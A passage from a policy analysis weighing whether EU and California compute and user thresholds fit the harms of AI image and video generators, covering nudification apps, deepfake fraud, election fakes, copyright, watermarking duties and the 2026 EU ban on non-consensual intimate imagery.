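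Other tools did similar harm earlier and with less compute. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), open-source models made "nudification" cheap and easy. Websites and phone apps built on them turn a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude. Such sites had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. In February of that year, fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school. The analysis doesn't identify the models behind particular apps, but the open image models released by early 2024 whose training compute is known used at most 5.0 × 10^22 FLOP, half the EU's lower threshold.

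A larger model might make a more convincing picture, but that adds little to the harm once classmates can recognise the victim. People can humiliate someone even with an image that everyone knows is fake.

Small open models can also produce sexual abuse imagery of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that works to remove such material, warned in 2023 that offenders were using open-source image models on their own computers, where no company can refuse or report a request. Changing a training threshold now would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

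### Fraud and political deception

In a Hong Kong case that became public in February 2024, a multinational company lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call in which every other participant, including the chief financial officer, was fake. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the criminals worked from publicly available footage of the people they imitated. A target with many public recordings is easier to imitate, whatever the size of the model. Sora, the only video generator of that time that Epoch AI placed above 10^25 FLOP, didn't open to ordinary subscribers until ten months after the case, so the fraud didn't depend on public access to it.

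Compute may matter more in other kinds of fraud. In December 2024 the FBI warned that generative AI makes it easier to produce counterfeit identity documents. A forged passport needs small, correct lettering, which weaker image models tend to get wrong, so the best models probably had an advantage at first. Models that use less compute will probably catch up, as they have on other measures of quality.

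The committee's two main examples of political deception depended on fake voices. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, recordings spread in which a leading candidate seemed to boast of rigging the vote and talk about raising the price of beer. He lost, though this doesn't prove that the recordings changed the result. In July 2024 Musk shared a video in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice described her as a "diversity hire", and he said two days later that it was satire. A threshold for image and video models would have been irrelevant to both. Much of their effect came from the speaker's fame and the timing of the release, which don't depend on the size of the model.

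At first, probably only the most capable video models will be able to make a long, consistent video of an event that never happened, with sound and several camera angles, so in this case more compute could bring more harm.

### Copyright

Training compute is a better guide to copyright problems, because a larger run normally processes more pictures or clips. Under Adobe's formula for image models, a run with ten times the compute uses about three times the data, although some of that data will be repeated pictures.

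Compute does not track the harm to individual artists. Someone can fine-tune an open model on one illustrator's work in perhaps a day on eight chips, and then compete directly with that illustrator. Even a large model may not reproduce any particular picture closely. Compute therefore gives some indication of how many rights holders a developer may have affected, but little indication of how much any one of them lost.

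### The ban that applies from December 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. One concerns AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material, with an exception for lawful work such as criminal investigations. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, but the prohibitions apply only from 2 December.

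Neither was in the European Commission's proposal of November 2025. The Council added its version in March 2026, while Parliament was proposing a similar one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. That was about two months after the Grok scandal became news.

A company may not put a system on the market if it is meant for making such material. The same goes for a general image generator if two conditions hold:

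- the design or capabilities of the system make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

The European Union's recitals list safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably work. If someone gets round them, the developer's obligations depend partly on how it released the system, and the recitals mention open-source releases specifically.

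That leaves some doubt about open models. The ban applies to AI systems, and under the Act a model alone is only a component of a system. A developer who publishes a model with software to run it has probably released a system. If someone else fine-tunes the model to make nude images and offers it as an app, that person is responsible for the app, and the original developer may argue that the fine-tuning was a significant modification.

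The ban also doesn't cover everything that people objected to in the outcry over Grok. It doesn't apply to a realistic picture of a woman in a bikini if the picture shows no intimate parts, so many of the 3 million sexualised images might have been legal under this rule. The ban on use covers only "deployers", which under the AI Act excludes people acting privately. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home would instead be subject to criminal law or a national privacy law.

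Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The maximum fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models are much lower.

Training compute can still affect who enforces the ban. In the European Union, the AI Office has sole responsibility for most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. The Commission's test for a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP of training compute. If a company builds an app on its own image model, the AI Office would usually be responsible for the app if the model meets that test, and a national authority would normally be responsible if it doesn't.

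National enforcement may be weaker. The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. The small tools below every compute threshold are the ones most likely to be overseen by national authorities.

### Marking generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets two main duties for images and video. Providers must mark what their systems generate in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial, although a discreet notice is enough for an obviously artistic or satirical work. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December, the day the new prohibitions began, to comply with the marking duty. Jarovsky notes that the fines go up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

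California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. It covers images, video and audio but not text, according to the National Law Review. Providers must embed information in each output identifying the provider, the system and the time of creation, and give users a free tool to check for it.

At first, the law applied only to generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users. That limit lasted 59 days, until SB 1000 (text published by CalMatters, 2026) removed it with immediate effect on 30 September. The law now covers any generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that providers no longer have to offer users a visible label, but that the requirement for a hidden one remains. A small provider can comply with part of the law by directing users to someone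 else's checking tool.

From 1 January 2027, websites that host models for download may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the required information, according to CalMatters. Together with the end of the user limit, this could affect thousands of small open models. The law requires hidden marks only as far as technically feasible, and it's unclear what that means for a model that anyone can modify.

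Watermarks are most useful against deception by people who use ordinary commercial services. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls watermarking "in its infancy" because people can remove the marks fairly easily or add them to real pictures. Watermarks also don't help victims of fake sexual images, who suffer even when viewers know the images are fake.

### Counting users instead of FLOP

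Unlike training compute, a user count measures how widely a tool is used. Nudification sites together had about 33 million visits a month in early 2024, so California's former user threshold might have covered the largest of them, while the EU's compute thresholds probably covered none. California removed its threshold because lawmakers wanted every generated picture to carry the same information, and a picture from an obscure tool can mislead just as many people once it is on a large platform.

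User numbers remain in other rules, which mostly concern where content spreads:

| Rule | Number of users | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| California, AI generators | 1 million a month | Marking duties, until 30 September 2026 |
| California, large online platforms | 2 million a month | Duties to read and pass on information about a file's origin |
| EU, very large online platforms | 45 million a month | AI Office supervises AI systems built into the platform |
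| EU, Annex XIII of the AI Act | 10,000 business users | Presumption that a general-purpose model has a wide reach |

The last of these numbers can count toward a decision that a model poses systemic risk. It is low for a popular image model that businesses use through an online service.

### What the 10^23 criterion can still do

The compute thresholds were never meant to stop fake nudes or fraudulent video calls. The lower one governs documentation and copyright duties, for which training compute is a fair if imperfect guide. A company that uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model has usually collected a great deal of other people's work and can afford to write a summary of it.

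As training takes less compute, FLOP becomes a worse guide to how many people have an interest in the training data. The image model Lens, for example, is already close to the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. With an autoencoder that compresses more, its developers could train on the same 800 million pictures and stay well below the threshold. Just as many photographers and illustrators would have an interest in the data, but the developer would probably not have to publish a summary of it. A threshold based on the number of training works would fit the summary's aim better than FLOP, though developers would have to count duplicates and licensed pictures consistently.

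### Whether a video model can pose a systemic risk

The 10^25 presumption has a different purpose, which is to identify models with systemic risk. The AI Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of harm to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights, and the harm must be able to spread widely. The European Union's 2026 amendments didn't change Article 51, which contains the 10^25 figure.

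The EU's code of practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply, names four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model that only makes video can't write malicious code, and it seems unlikely to contribute much to a weapons programme or escape human control.

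Harmful manipulation is the plausible risk. The code defines it as deliberately distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. A video model might contribute by producing false footage of a bank failing or soldiers firing on a crowd, in hundreds of versions for different audiences. But most of the planning, targeting and distribution would need other tools. A native multimodal model that could also write the messages and choose the audiences would pose a greater risk than the same video generator alone.

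Signatories to the code are also expected to look for other systemic risks, and its examples include child abuse imagery and intimate images made without consent. But these are hard to treat as systemic risks of a large video model, because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. If a model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP can cause the same harm, the risk doesn't meet that definition. A provider could make that argument to the AI Office, although the Office might answer that a popular service with good video makes the abuse far more widespread.

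The threshold is therefore most justified when a large model can do something harmful before smaller ones can. If the compute needed for a given quality falls threefold a year, testing the first model would give regulators, banks and election authorities about two years to prepare before a model with a tenth of the compute could do the same. The threshold wouldn't help if the ability first appeared in a smaller model, which is why van der Geest proposes comparing each model with the best of its own type and adding tests of capabilities and effects.

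### Where the trend matters

| Aim of the rule | If training compute rises | If it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sexual images made without consent and abuse imagery | Same legal duties | Same legal duties, but more people can train or adapt a model themselves, so enforcement gets harder |
| Help people recognise generated content | Same legal duties | More small providers to check |
| Document training and respect copyright | The 10^23 criterion covers nearly every serious generator | Developers that use just as many works can drop below it |
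| Prepare for new large-scale risks from video | More video models pass 10^25, including some that add no new risk | Models with new abilities can appear below 10^25 |

Only the last two aims depend on where the EU sets its thresholds. For the first two, effective safeguards and staff who can find the people behind an app help a regulator more than a more accurate FLOP count does.
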